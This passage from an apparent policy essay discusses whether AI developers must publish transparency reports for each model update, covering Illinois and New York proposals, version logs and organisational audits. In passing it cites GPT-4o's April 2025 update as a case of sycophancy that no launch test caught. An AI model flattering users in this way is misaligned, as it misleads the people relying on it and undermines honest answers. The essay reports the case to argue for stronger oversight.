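Developers have good reasons not to want a full report for every update. The maker of the coding agent would have to publish 144 a month, and few people would read them. Requiring each report before release could delay urgent repairs. Companies might also release several changes at once, which would make it harder to find the cause of a new fault. A detailed account of the reward signal could help competitors, and attackers could learn from it what to exploit.

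A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would waive the transparency report if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it has already evaluated. The waiver is sensible for a change like correcting a typo in a training file. But it would fail when the developer is mistaken, as OpenAI was when it expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle.

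The reply to the developers is that they don't have to treat every update alike. If software kept a public log of versions, a full report could be due only when the model differed by a set amount from the last version that people properly examined. Developers could release urgent repairs first and explain them a few days later. The state laws already let companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

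It is harder to decide how much a model can change before its developer must report the update. A limit based on test scores could miss a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which no launch test measured, so developers should probably have to report the use of a new reward signal even if the scores barely change.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, takes a more radical approach and argues that a law on frontier AI should regulate large developers as organisations instead of regulating each model. For frequent updates, this could mean examining who may change a reward signal, which tests can block a release and how quickly the company can restore an old version. Illinois's yearly audit partly does this, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has followed its own framework. A bad update can still pass a sound procedure, so this kind of oversight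 works best alongside a log of what the company released.

New York may be able to act first in requiring developers to log updates and measure each version against the last one they reported. Its law allows the state office to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, which could include these two.
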